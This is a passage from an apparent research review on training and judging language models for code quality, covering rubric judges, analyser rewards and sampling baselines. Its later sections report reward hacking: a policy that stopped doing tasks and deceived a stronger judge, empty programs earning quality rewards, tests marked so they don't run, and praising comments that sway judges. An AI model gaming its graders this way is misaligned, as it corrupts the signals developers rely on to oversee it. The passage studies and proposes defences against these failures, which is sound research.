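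A low score doesn't show whether a model writes poor code or code that doesn't work, because a patch gets 0 for either kind of blocker. Cognition also reports the pass rate, which is the share of patches that clear every blocker. The difference between the pass rate and the score shows how many points patches lose on the other criteria. Kadam puts this quality penalty at 1.25 to 7.59 points for current frontier models. On a security benchmark, by contrast, the same models wrote working but insecure code on roughly four in ten tasks.

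The small penalty understates the remaining quality problems. Some quality faults, like the split warning message, are blockers, so they lower the pass rate and aren't counted in the penalty. Passing patches also get full credit for the blocking criteria, since they must meet all of them to pass. Suppose a model passes 50% of tasks and scores 45%. Its passing patches then satisfy 90% of the rubric on average. If the blocking criteria carry half the weight, those patches meet only 80% of the remaining criteria, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

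Across thirteen current models, Kadam found a correlation of 0.91 between scores on FrontierCode, which uses a rubric, and the share of DeepSWE tasks solved, which depends on tests alone. Much of that correlation comes from very weak models, which do badly on both benchmarks. Among the six strongest models in the table that Cognition published with SWE-2, the correlation is only about 0.45. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the figures fit the idea that tests separate weak models from strong ones but are less useful for predicting which strong model's patches a maintainer would prefer.

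Another judge might also rank neighbouring models differently. Kadam had judges from two vendors score shorter programs for maintainability. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 on individual programs and 0.79 on the averages of the thirteen models. Three software engineers rated 114 of the programs, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the main judge's scores. That is far better than the result for CoReEval's judges, perhaps because Kadam's main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is much newer. But the engineers were Kadam's colleagues and probably share some ideas about good code.

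### Code that decays as an agent extends it

METR's maintainers and FrontierCode's rubrics both assess one change at a time. Some faults build up over many changes, none of which looks bad. Suppose a program exports reports, and a customer asks for XML. The agent adds this branch to the export function:

```python
    elif kind == "xml":
        lines = ["<rows>"]
        for row in report.rows:
            lines.append(f"<row>{row.name}</row>")
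        lines.append("</rows>")
        return "\n".join(lines)
```

The new branch is a short, clear change that touches nothing else. If it is the tenth such branch, the function is now a hundred lines long and contains the same loop ten times, so anyone who wants to add a column has to edit every branch. A judge that sees only the new lines would give all ten changes high marks.

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark from 2026, measures this kind of decay by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs as new requirements arrive. It tracks verbosity (the share of redundant or duplicated code) and structural erosion, which rises as complexity becomes concentrated in a few functions. In Kadam's summary, erosion rose in 77% of the trajectories, and the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python projects. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints. Telling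 the agents to write good code made their first versions cleaner but did not slow the decay.

Those results come from automatic measures, not from maintainers, and the human projects are only a rough comparison because people wrote them under different conditions. Across Kadam's thirteen models, those that solved more DeepSWE tasks had less erosion (a correlation of −0.97). The problem may shrink as models improve, but the correlation doesn't show whether the best models have stopped the decay or only slowed it.

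Some rubrics may make the decay worse. FrontierCode limits how many files and lines a patch may change, and the agentic rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues reward small, local edits. This is sound advice for a single request, and reviewers are right to dislike unrelated changes. But fixing the ten branches means rewriting the function, a large edit that no single request calls for. A policy that loses points for every such edit would learn to add an eleventh branch. FrontierCode's maintainers can allow for this when they set the limits for each task, which a general style guide can't do.

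Showing the judge the whole file would expose the repeated loops, and comparing the file before and after the change would show whether the change made it worse, but the judge would still not have the next request. A more direct measure is to make that request and check whether the code can be changed to meet it. Kadam describes such an experiment with MaintainCoder, a system in which several agents agree on a design before one of them writes the code. After the requirements changed, at least one of five attempts at the revised program was correct on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for the same kind of model without the system. Other multi-agent systems scored high on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula based on length and complexity, but their programs were correct less often after the requirements changed.

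Using later requests as a training reward would take a lot of compute. If the policy writes 16 versions of a program and the grader tries five later requests on each, every task needs 80 more agent runs. The reward would also depend on which requests the developer chose, since a design that makes a new export format easy to add may make a new column harder to add.

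## Training experiments that reward code quality

A judge that agrees with maintainers about finished code may still teach bad habits to a model trained on its scores, and only a training experiment can show whether it does. The experiment needs a control, usually the same model trained without the quality reward, and a held-out measure, meaning a judge, tool or group of people that scores the trained model but was not used in its reward. In two of the experiments below, people rated the quality of the trained models' code. Both took their quality reward from static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it, rather than from a judge.

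### One judge for both training and measurement

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) was an early attempt to train a model on a judge's opinions of code. The researchers collected 10,000 coding instructions, with four answers to each drawn from a pool of 14 language models. GPT-3.5 scored and ranked the answers on five coding preferences. The researchers trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct and compared it with the same model before training.

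Kadam reports that after training, the model scored 7.08 on the project's own benchmark, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 7.18. Its share of correct programs rose from 37.9% to 43.1%. The versions trained with DPO scored slightly below one trained only with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learning from ranked pairs helped.

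The larger problem is that GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and assigned the benchmark scores. If a judge overrates code with many comments, and training raises the average score it gives from 5 to 7, the gain could come from better code, more comments or both. Scoring more programs with the same judge wouldn't show how much came from each. A second judge would help only if it didn't share the bias.

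GPT-3.5 generally preferred its own answers and GPT-4's to those from models with downloadable weights. The two OpenAI models may have written better code, but a preference for its own family's style would produce the same result, and training would have taught that style to the new model. Tests measured the rise in correct programs, so that result doesn't depend on GPT-3.5's preferences, but it doesn't show whether the code became more readable.

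The problem also occurs with graders other than judges. Kadam notes that REAL, a method that rewards code using program-analysis tools, also uses those tools to evaluate the trained model.

### Rewards from static analysers, checked by people

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, rewarded three small models for code quality and then asked people to compare the results. They measured quality with a library that combines existing analysers, such as Pylint and Mypy, with their own checks, and no part of the reward came from a judge. The library looks for faults in maintainability, security, performance and reliability, such as needlessly complex functions, unused code, missing documentation, weak cryptography and infinite loops.

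Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, then

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

The first low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score from 1 to 0.5, while the tenth lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09. A policy therefore gains most by removing the last few faults from nearly clean code, and very little by improving code that has many. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, which favors short programs because they have less code to find fault with. The model trained with this reward wrote shorter code on average than the control.

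The full reward was

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Format measures whether the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of tests passed. A program can earn the quality reward without passing any tests. By these formulas, a program that fails every test but has no findings gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while one that passes every test but has one finding of medium severity (weight 2.5) gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. The paper also describes the quality reward as an average of the library's scores, so a single finding may have lowered the reward less in practice, but the reward still lets quality make up for failed tests.

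Standard programming benchmarks were too simple to show differences in code quality, so Robeyns and Aitchison had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python problems with deliberately poor starting code. In one problem, the starting code opens a log file and computes cryptographic hashes of category names, though the task requires neither. The control models received the same group-relative training without the quality reward. The table gives results on problems kept out of training.

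| Model | Quality score, control | Quality score, with reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The quality scores rose for all three models, but this is expected because the same library supplied the reward and the scores, so the correctness results are more informative. The paper concludes that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo scored 8.8 points below the control, a drop of more than a quarter. The missing gate may be the cause, since removing an unused import is probably easier for a weak model than solving the problem, and the reward gives more weight to clean code than to correct code. Qwen's 12-point gain is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, because there were so few problems and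 the paper gives no margins of error.

Human annotators compared pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, shown in random order, and chose the one of higher quality without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that a quality reward can produce improvements that people notice, and that the model had not merely learned to satisfy the analysers.

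It is less clear why the annotators preferred one model's code. The comparison wasn't limited to working programs, and the preferred model also passed more tests, so some annotators may have been rejecting bugs. The paper describes the annotators as experts but doesn't report how many there were. Some of the improvements are also visible at a glance. For a function that adds up the prices on a shopping list, the control imported a module it never used and set a flag it never read, while the model trained with the quality reward did neither. In a different pair, however, the model trained with the quality reward computed a hash of its input and never used it, a fault that a reviewer would spot immediately.

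### A judge with rubrics for visual code

Analysers can find an unused variable but can't tell whether a variable's name fits its purpose, so a language-model judge would be the more interesting source of reward. *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used one to train models that write code for charts, web pages and vector graphics. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each task, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the code against one set of criteria and the rendered image against another. Programs that failed to run or render scored 0.

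The weights depended on the task. For charts, code and image each counted for half. For web pages written from a text description, the code counted for 40%. When the task was to copy an interface from a screenshot, the code counted for 20%, the image for 50%, and an overall page score for 30%.

In one of the paper's examples, a model had copied a company's web page, but the footer lay across the list of services and covered part of a button. The five code criteria were that the product blocks had a teal background, that they were stacked vertically, that the heading was centred, that the footer was dark, and that it contained the copyright notice. The page met all five, but scored only 0.18 on the image criteria and 78 out of 100 overall. With the weights for copying an interface, the reward would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.52, including 0.2 from the code criteria.

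None of the five criteria concerns readability or maintainability. The paper's instructions for writing code rubrics for web pages also cover content, layout and whether the page will render. One recurring criterion is that the page's styling be inside the page, with no outside dependencies. That suits a one-page demonstration, but on a larger site, changing a colour would mean editing many files. So although a judge reads the code, PrismaCoder is evidence about rewarding code that produces the right picture.

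Sun and colleagues trained the released models from the 9- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples filtered by the rubrics, then with reinforcement learning using the rubric reward. To test whether the recipe works on other models, they repeated it on Gemma 4 31B and a Qwen3-VL model, and compared each model after reinforcement learning with its fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning improved all twelve benchmark scores on both models. The benchmarks used both fixed comparisons and judges.

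Even scores from judges that were not used in the reward could move in opposite directions. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1's score for how well the Gemma model's web pages did their task rose from 76.2 to 84.0, while GPT-5.5's fell from 77.8 to 75.4. Both judges' scores for appearance rose, by 9 and 12 points. With only one held-out judge, the conclusion about task performance would have depended on which judge was used.

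Sun and colleagues compared rubrics with a single overall score. In a small experiment on Python charts, the model trained with the rubric reward scored 6.9 points higher on ChartMimic, a chart-copying benchmark, than the one trained with the overall score. But they didn't train a model on the image criteria alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the code criteria. The cost of judging may be one reason they didn't. A full training run needed about 808,000 requests to the judge, two for each chart or web page evaluated. At the paper's prices of about 1 cent per chart and 4 cents per web page, that comes to roughly $4,000 to $16,000.

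The paper's human study doesn't settle the matter either. Twenty annotators and three model judges scored 100 examples from the training data, and each example received overall and rubric scores from both groups. Agreement between people and judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.30 to 0.51 for overall scores and 0.86 to 0.92 with the rubric. Because the people also used the rubric, the higher figures mostly show that people and models give the same answers to questions such as whether the footer is dark, not that the rubric's total matches what a person would think of the code without it. The annotators also didn't rate anything the trained models had written.

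### Rubrics for solving the problem

A rubric reward can also be based on how a program solves its problem. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about mathematics but repeats its experiment on 12,000 programming problems. For each problem, GPT-5 compared correct and flawed solutions and wrote criteria based on the differences. Some criteria describe the steps of a sound solution, some list common errors, and others give credit for optional insights, such as a shorter derivation. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, was the judge.

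The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. The first was rewarded only for passing tests, using DAPO, a variant of group-relative training. The second received a single reward for the whole answer that combined the test result with the rubric verdicts. The third used the researchers' step-wise method. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved on four benchmarks, as measured only by tests.

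| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 80.5 | 68.8 | 12.6 |
| Tests only | 40.1 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 30.7 |
| Tests and whole-answer rubric | 40.9 | 87.8 | 75.1 | 29.5 |
| Tests and step-wise rubric | 41.9 | 88.0 | 76.6 | 30.7 |

The whole-answer rubric did not beat tests alone on MBPP+ or TACO, but the differences were small. The deficit on MBPP+ was eight of 378 problems, which could easily be chance. The rubric seems to have made little difference once tests were available, whereas in mathematics it raised the same model's average score by 1.7 points over DAPO.

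This null result provides little evidence about rewarding readability, because the rubrics focused on solving the problem, which tests already measure. A readability rubric would measure something the tests miss. Nobody checked whether the rubric changed how readable the programs were.

The step-wise method is more relevant, because it addresses a weakness of ordinary group-relative training, where every token in a program has the same advantage. The policy writes its answer in numbered steps, and the judge assigns each criterion to a step. The algorithm then compares the rubric score of a step with the scores of the same step in the policy's other answers:

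token's advantage = answer's test advantage + step's rubric advantage

With this method, a correct step in a failed answer can still earn some credit. The method beat the whole-answer rubric by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four programming benchmarks, but LiveCodeBench was the only one where it clearly beat tests alone.

Kadam's review describes a difficulty in training models to write secure code. Safe and unsafe programs often differ in only a few tokens, such as a call that cleans up user input, and a reward for the whole program dilutes the difference. Methods such as SVEN and SafeCoder therefore train only on the parts that differ. Many faults in code quality, such as a badly named variable, are just as local and present the same difficulty.

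A quality rubric could use the same step-wise approach. Xie and colleagues divide each step's rubric advantage by its own standard deviation so that test and rubric signals have the same size. With a quality rubric, this scaling could make negligible differences in naming count as much as whether the program works.

### What the training literature measures

Kadam's review includes 124 studies that train models to write better code. Most target speed or security, and a minority target readability and maintainability. Correctness was measured in 114 of the studies, but only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. About a fifth used human evaluation of any kind.

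Quality judgments are more established as a way to select training data. For example, Seed-Coder's developers had a language model score code for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then trained a smaller model to imitate the scores so that they could filter code in bulk. Such projects usually report only whether the final model's programs work. One exception, described in Kadam's review, used a tool to remove design faults from the training code, and two models trained on the cleaned code wrote about 80% fewer such faults. However, only 91.3% of the code that the tool rewrote was still correct.

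Cleaning the training data avoids some of the risks of a reward, because the model doesn't write new code in response to a judge's scores. But it can't give the model feedback on its own mistakes, and it doesn't show whether developers find the resulting code easier to work with.

### The sampling baseline

Kadam also ran new experiments comparing training with best-of-n sampling, a much simpler way to use a quality score. The model writes several programs for one task, and a ranking program picks the best. Kadam's ranker discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, then chooses the one with the fewest analyser findings, weighted by severity.

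Sampling several programs and keeping the best can raise quality without further training. If the quality of a model's programs roughly follows a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical one, provided the ranker can identify it. A trained model whose programs are one standard deviation better has therefore only matched the best of four samples from the original model. Comparing a trained model with one sample from an untrained model doesn't account for the gain available from sampling.

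Kadam trained two versions of Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters, each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used programs that passed their tests and had no findings. DPO used pairs of working programs in which the preferred one had fewer findings. Group-relative reinforcement learning rewarded programs for passing the tests and having no findings. Kadam included the tests because REAL's policy had learned to write empty code when quality was the only reward.

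The trained models also drew four samples per task and used the same ranker, so the table shows what training adds beyond sampling. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was not used in training and scored each program from 1 to 5.

| Method | Findings per 1,000 lines, 31B | Judge's score, 31B | Findings per 1,000 lines, 26B | Judge's score, 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no training | 26.5 | 3.74 | 28.9 | 3.96 |
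| Best of four, no training | 19.2 | 4.48 | 20.7 | 4.27 |
| Fine-tuning, best of four | 16.7 | 4.54 | 18.1 | 4.37 |
| DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 4.51 | 16.7 | 4.19 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 14.0 | 4.44 |

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the findings that remained after sampling, but it barely changed the judge's score on the larger model. That score rose from 3.74 to 4.51 overall, and sampling alone accounted for 0.74 of the 0.77-point gain. On the smaller model, reinforcement learning added 0.17 points beyond sampling, which is more than the margin of error. Scores from a second judge, from another vendor, also improved on one of the two models.

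Kadam and a colleague rated a sample of the programs without knowing which method had produced them. Their average ratings for the three training methods were 0.02 to 0.07 points above best-of-four, with a margin of about 0.26. So the analysers' counts improved a great deal, but the other measures changed little or not at all, possibly because the remaining findings were mostly ones that readers don't care about.

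The effect of training on correctness depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, which is old and probably contaminated, all three trained versions of the larger model scored 7.7 to 10.6 points lower than a single sample from the original. On problems from programming contests held after the model's training data ended, there was no significant difference. Kadam scored quality on every program, including those that failed their tests. This is a weakness because a short, broken program can look clean.

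Kadam's result seems to contradict Robeyns and Aitchison's, where people clearly preferred the code from a model trained with analyser rewards, but differences between the comparisons could explain this. Robeyns and Aitchison trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with planted faults and compared single answers. Their weak model had obvious faults to remove, such as unused imports copied from its starting code. Kadam's models were about ten times as large, and the ranker had already thrown out their worst attempts. An analyser reward may well improve code until the obvious faults are gone, and after that mainly raise the analyser's score.

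However, sampling costs four times as much for every answer, while a company pays for training once. In a separate comparison on the larger Gemma model, Kadam tested ten published training methods, nearly all of which needed only one answer per task. Seven beat a single sample from the untrained model on every measure of what they targeted, but only three beat the best of two samples. These counts don't account for margins of error. A company that serves millions of requests might prefer a trained model that only matches the best of two samples, because it would halve the cost of each answer.

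### The experiment that is still missing

Kadam's review, which covers studies up to October 2026, lists reward models among the signals that researchers have rarely used to improve any aspect of code quality. None of the experiments above trained a policy to write code that a judge rates as readable and then had developers check the result. Sun and colleagues rewarded visual results and required content, and Xie and colleagues rewarded sound problem-solving. Meta used a judge to help prepare preference data for its review system, but that system comments on code rather than writing it. Cursor and Cosine reward code quality in training, so a company may have run such an experiment internally, but outsiders couldn't use it to assess the method.

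The missing experiment would train a policy with a correctness gate and a prompted judge whose rubric covers readability and maintainability. Developers who didn't help write the rubric would then compare the resulting programs without knowing which model wrote each one. They should see only programs that pass their tests, so that bugs don't determine the outcome. Some developers should also modify the code, since a program can look tidy and still be hard to extend.

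A model trained with a quality reward should be compared with at least three alternatives. The first is the same model trained on tests alone, which shows whether the quality reward had any effect. The second is that test-trained model with the same judge choosing among several of its samples, which shows whether training with the judge improves on using it only for selection. The third is a model trained with static analysers as graders, which take far less compute to run than a judge. If developers liked the third model's code just as much, there would be little reason to use a judge.

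The study would also need more than the 159 comparisons Robeyns and Aitchison collected. Their margin of error near 50% is about 8 points either way, so they could detect a preference of 79% but not one of 55%. Reliably detecting a 55% preference takes nearly 800 comparisons, and a preference that small is plausible when both models already write decent code.

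## Training experiments in which the model exploits its judge

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the developer meant it to measure. A policy can do this without planning to, because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. The clearest experiments used rewards other than code-quality judges, such as a judge of general writing or a static analyser, and only some of their results carry over to code-quality judges.

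### How training magnifies a small bias

An invented example shows why even a slight bias matters. Suppose a policy writes four equally good solutions to one task, with 0, 10, 20 and 30 lines of comments. Each should score 0.60, but the judge adds 0.02 for every ten lines of comments.

| Lines of comments | Deserved score | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.34 |
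| 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.34 |

The scores differ by at most 0.06, but their standard deviation is only about 0.022, so dividing by it gives the solution with the most comments almost as large an advantage as program A got in the earlier example.

Random errors in the judge's scores can also produce large advantages, but they cancel out over many groups. If the errors were only random, the average advantage of the solution with the most comments would typically be within about 0.03 of zero over 1,000 groups. With the comment bonus, the average stays at 1.34, so the policy learns to write more comments.

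The bias has more influence once the policy writes consistently good code. Suppose the true quality of the four solutions also varies, independently of their comments. If its standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be early in training, the judge's scores correlate with the number of comments at only about 0.11. If training has narrowed it to 0.02, the correlation is about 0.75, so the same judge's scores now depend mainly on comments.

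Without the division, the four advantages would be −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Groups with real differences in quality would then count for much more, but the bias would still consistently push training in the same direction, only more slowly. With yes/no verdicts, a bonus this small has no effect unless it changes a verdict, and any change favours comments.

Yu and colleagues deliberately enlarge small differences by rescaling the scores for each criterion within a group, because an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9 on a measure of text similarity. With a cutoff of 0.5, their formula would turn 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 into 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00. This makes sense when a program computes the scores, since even small differences are then real, but it would be a bad idea for a judge's finely graded ratings. Their own judge can give only 0, 0.5 or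 1, so a slight bias would rarely change its scores.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In this account, reward hacking occurs when training leads the policy to exploit the judge's bias more and more while true quality stays flat or falls. By that definition, a policy that adds comments while its code also improves isn't hacking yet, although its reward already overstates the improvement.

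### Training with one judge and checking with a stronger one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with one judge and had a stronger judge rate the results. The prompts were general instructions, such as requests for short essays, and the study did not concern code quality.

The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which rated answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its ratings. Some gave a rating immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the stronger judge's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward in group-relative training for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. During training, the small judge and the stronger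 judge both rated the policies' answers to test prompts.

Most policies trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually got its top rating of 9. The stronger judge's ratings rose and then fell. Training against larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy was hacking its reward severely by the end. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model did not prevent this.

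Rubrics didn't stop the policy from learning to exploit the 14-billion-parameter judge either, although they improved that judge's agreement with the stronger judge. The stronger judge wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both while it learned to rate answers and while it supplied rewards. The table gives each judge's agreement with the stronger judge on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha) and how the stronger judge rated the resulting policies.

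| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement on fixed answers | Stronger judge's ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | low |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | high |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | high |
| 8B, reasoning not learned from the stronger judge | 0.86 | low |

Agreement on fixed answers evidently didn't predict which judges would resist exploitation during training. These agreement figures are also far higher than 0.52, the best alpha between a judge and the students who rated Java methods for readability. A readability judge would therefore start with much lower agreement, although agreeing with another model is probably easier than agreeing with people.

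### What the stronger judge missed

The reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. As policies trained against them, the stronger judge's ratings also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the most successful policy, which they had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. They found that it had stopped doing what users asked and consistently wrote text that led the stronger judge to rate an unhelpful answer highly.

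Reasoning helped somewhat. Even the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, led to less severe hacking and a higher peak score than the same model without reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped, as policies exploited a judge that wrote about 200 tokens per verdict less severely than one that wrote about 43. But all these measurements came from the stronger judge, which at least one policy had learned to deceive, so they don't show how much the answers improved.

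The stronger judge gave high ratings only to policies trained against judges that had learned from its written reasoning. Policies trained against the other reasoning judges fooled only the judge they had trained with. Learning from the written reasoning likely gave the small judges the stronger judge's blind spots along with its standards, so text that fooled them also fooled the stronger judge.

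The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment, which is a serious problem for held-out judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on harder prompts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2% there by similar means. The researchers rewrote the stronger judge's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but the judge still missed it. Both deceived judges came from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have done better. Newer judges may also be harder to fool, but newer policies are better at finding weaknesses.

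*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more diverse check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An answer meets a criterion only if all three judges agree that it does. If each judge were wrong 20% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the panel would accept only 0.8% of the criteria that an answer fails, but also only 51% of those it meets. The panel will therefore score answers lower than a single judge from the start, so a developer should look for a gap between the two scores that grows during training. The panel offers much less protection if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

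The panel also applies the same rubric as the training judge, which isolates the training judge's mistakes but can't reveal a fault in the rubric. If a rubric requires a comment on every function, the panel will reward needless comments just as the training judge does. A held-out measure of code quality therefore needs a different rubric, or people who judge the code without one.

### When to stop, and how much to read

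Stopping training early is an easy defence, but it requires a measure that falls when quality does. With the judges that didn't reason, the stronger judge's ratings peaked clearly, and stopping there would have saved a better policy. The ratings had no such peak with the reasoning judges, so a developer who kept the highest-rated version of the Llama policy would have picked one that no longer did its task. The sudden rise in ratings late in training would have been a better warning than their level.

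Yu and colleagues saved their policies every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best average score on 15 benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks have answer keys, so persuasive writing doesn't raise the average much. Using the same benchmarks to choose a version and report its results makes the figures somewhat optimistic, but Yu and colleagues treated the rival method the same way. Readability has no answer key, so a developer would need regular ratings from people to stop training at the right time.

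Human spot checks were what exposed the Llama policy. If an exploit appears in a share p of outputs, the chance of finding at least one in n random outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone who reads 100 outputs has a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once if it appears in 3% of outputs, and a 63% chance if it appears in 1%. These figures assume that the reader recognises the exploit. An essay prompt without an essay is hard to miss, but a program with six unnecessary comments looks normal by itself. The reader would notice the added comments more easily by comparing programs written for the same task early and late in training.

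Checking a grader by hand in advance, as Cognition does for FrontierCode, is also useful, but it can't replace this because a policy in training tries far more solutions than any rubric author can.

### Empty programs and the correctness gate

In code, a correctness gate would catch a policy that stopped doing its task, because the tests would fail. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents REAL, a method that takes its quality reward from program analysis instead of a judge. A program gets 1 if the analysis finds no faults and 0 otherwise. In early experiments on a security dataset that used this reward alone, with no reward for working code, the policy learned to write empty code or nothing but comments.

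The researchers then compared rewards on 519 programming problems. They measured maintainability with MyPy, which checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type information. REAL averages the quality reward with the share of tests passed, and code that doesn't run gets −1.

| Model | Reward | Passes all tests | No faults found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
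| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | No training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality reward alone, the smallest model wrote almost perfectly clean programs that hardly ever worked. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 points of correctness, so a quality-only reward doesn't always produce empty code. This may be because the larger model could add the missing type information without breaking the program, while removing the flagged code was easier for the smaller one.

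Rewarding a model only for passing tests can also do damage. On a separate set of database tasks, this reward cut the share of the larger model's programs with no detected vulnerability from 88% to 6%. The reward did not account for vulnerabilities, so it gave the model no incentive to avoid them.

How much of this transfers to judges depends on the rubric. An empty file satisfies a rubric that contains only prohibitions, just as it passes MyPy, because it has no vague names, no needless code and no function with two tasks. A judge can notice that the file is empty, but one that applies each criterion literally may still give it full marks. Unlike MyPy, a judge can also be swayed by claims in the comments.

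In REAL, averaging the quality and test rewards was enough to prevent the collapse, because clean, working code scored highest. But a program that ran cleanly and failed every test still got 0.5, whereas a correctness gate would have given it zero. Yao and colleagues also noticed that the quality reward levelled off earlier in training than the test reward, presumably because it was easier to earn.

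### Gates with weak tests

A gate can only catch errors that its tests cover. Kadam tried a method without training in which a model revises its program in response to an analyser's warnings, with a gate that uses public tests. On HumanEval+, this lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 points for the two strongest models. There was a similar problem with sampling. As the two Gemma models wrote more candidates for the analyser-based ranker to choose from, the chosen programs passed fewer of the hidden tests, probably because the cleanest of many candidates is more likely to pass the visible tests but be wrong.

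As with Kadam's trained models, scores did not fall significantly on newer contest problems, so the effect may be partly specific to HumanEval+. Still, a training run produces many more programs than 16 samples per task, so a gate used in training should have more thorough tests than the few examples in a prompt.

Policies can also tamper with the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of reward hacking in which a model has learned to mark difficult tests so that they don't run. If the policy can edit the test files that the gate uses, broken code then gets the quality reward as well. Running a clean copy of the tests outside the policy's workspace prevents this particular trick.

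Tests cannot stop a policy from writing a working program and adding comments that praise it, because the program still passes and the comments influence only the judge. Moon and colleagues found that a comment as simple as "correct code" made judges more lenient, so a developer needs another way to protect the quality score.

### Taking decisions away from the judge

One such protection is to let a program decide every criterion it can, as Yu and colleagues do in their method, Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time on a clock in a photograph, a language model extracts the answer from the policy's response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct answer, so it can't copy that answer by mistake. A judge decides only the remaining criteria. It doesn't see the image, because it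 might otherwise solve the problem itself and credit the policy with an answer the policy never wrote.

They tested the trained grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 defective ones, 250 of each of four kinds. The last four columns show how often the grader gave defective responses credit they didn't deserve.

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to deceive |
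|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct answers visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The grader version without a program check was marginally the most accurate on ordinary responses. It was weak only on defective responses, which a policy has an incentive to produce. A developer who chose a grader by its accuracy on ordinary code could easily pick the more exploitable one.

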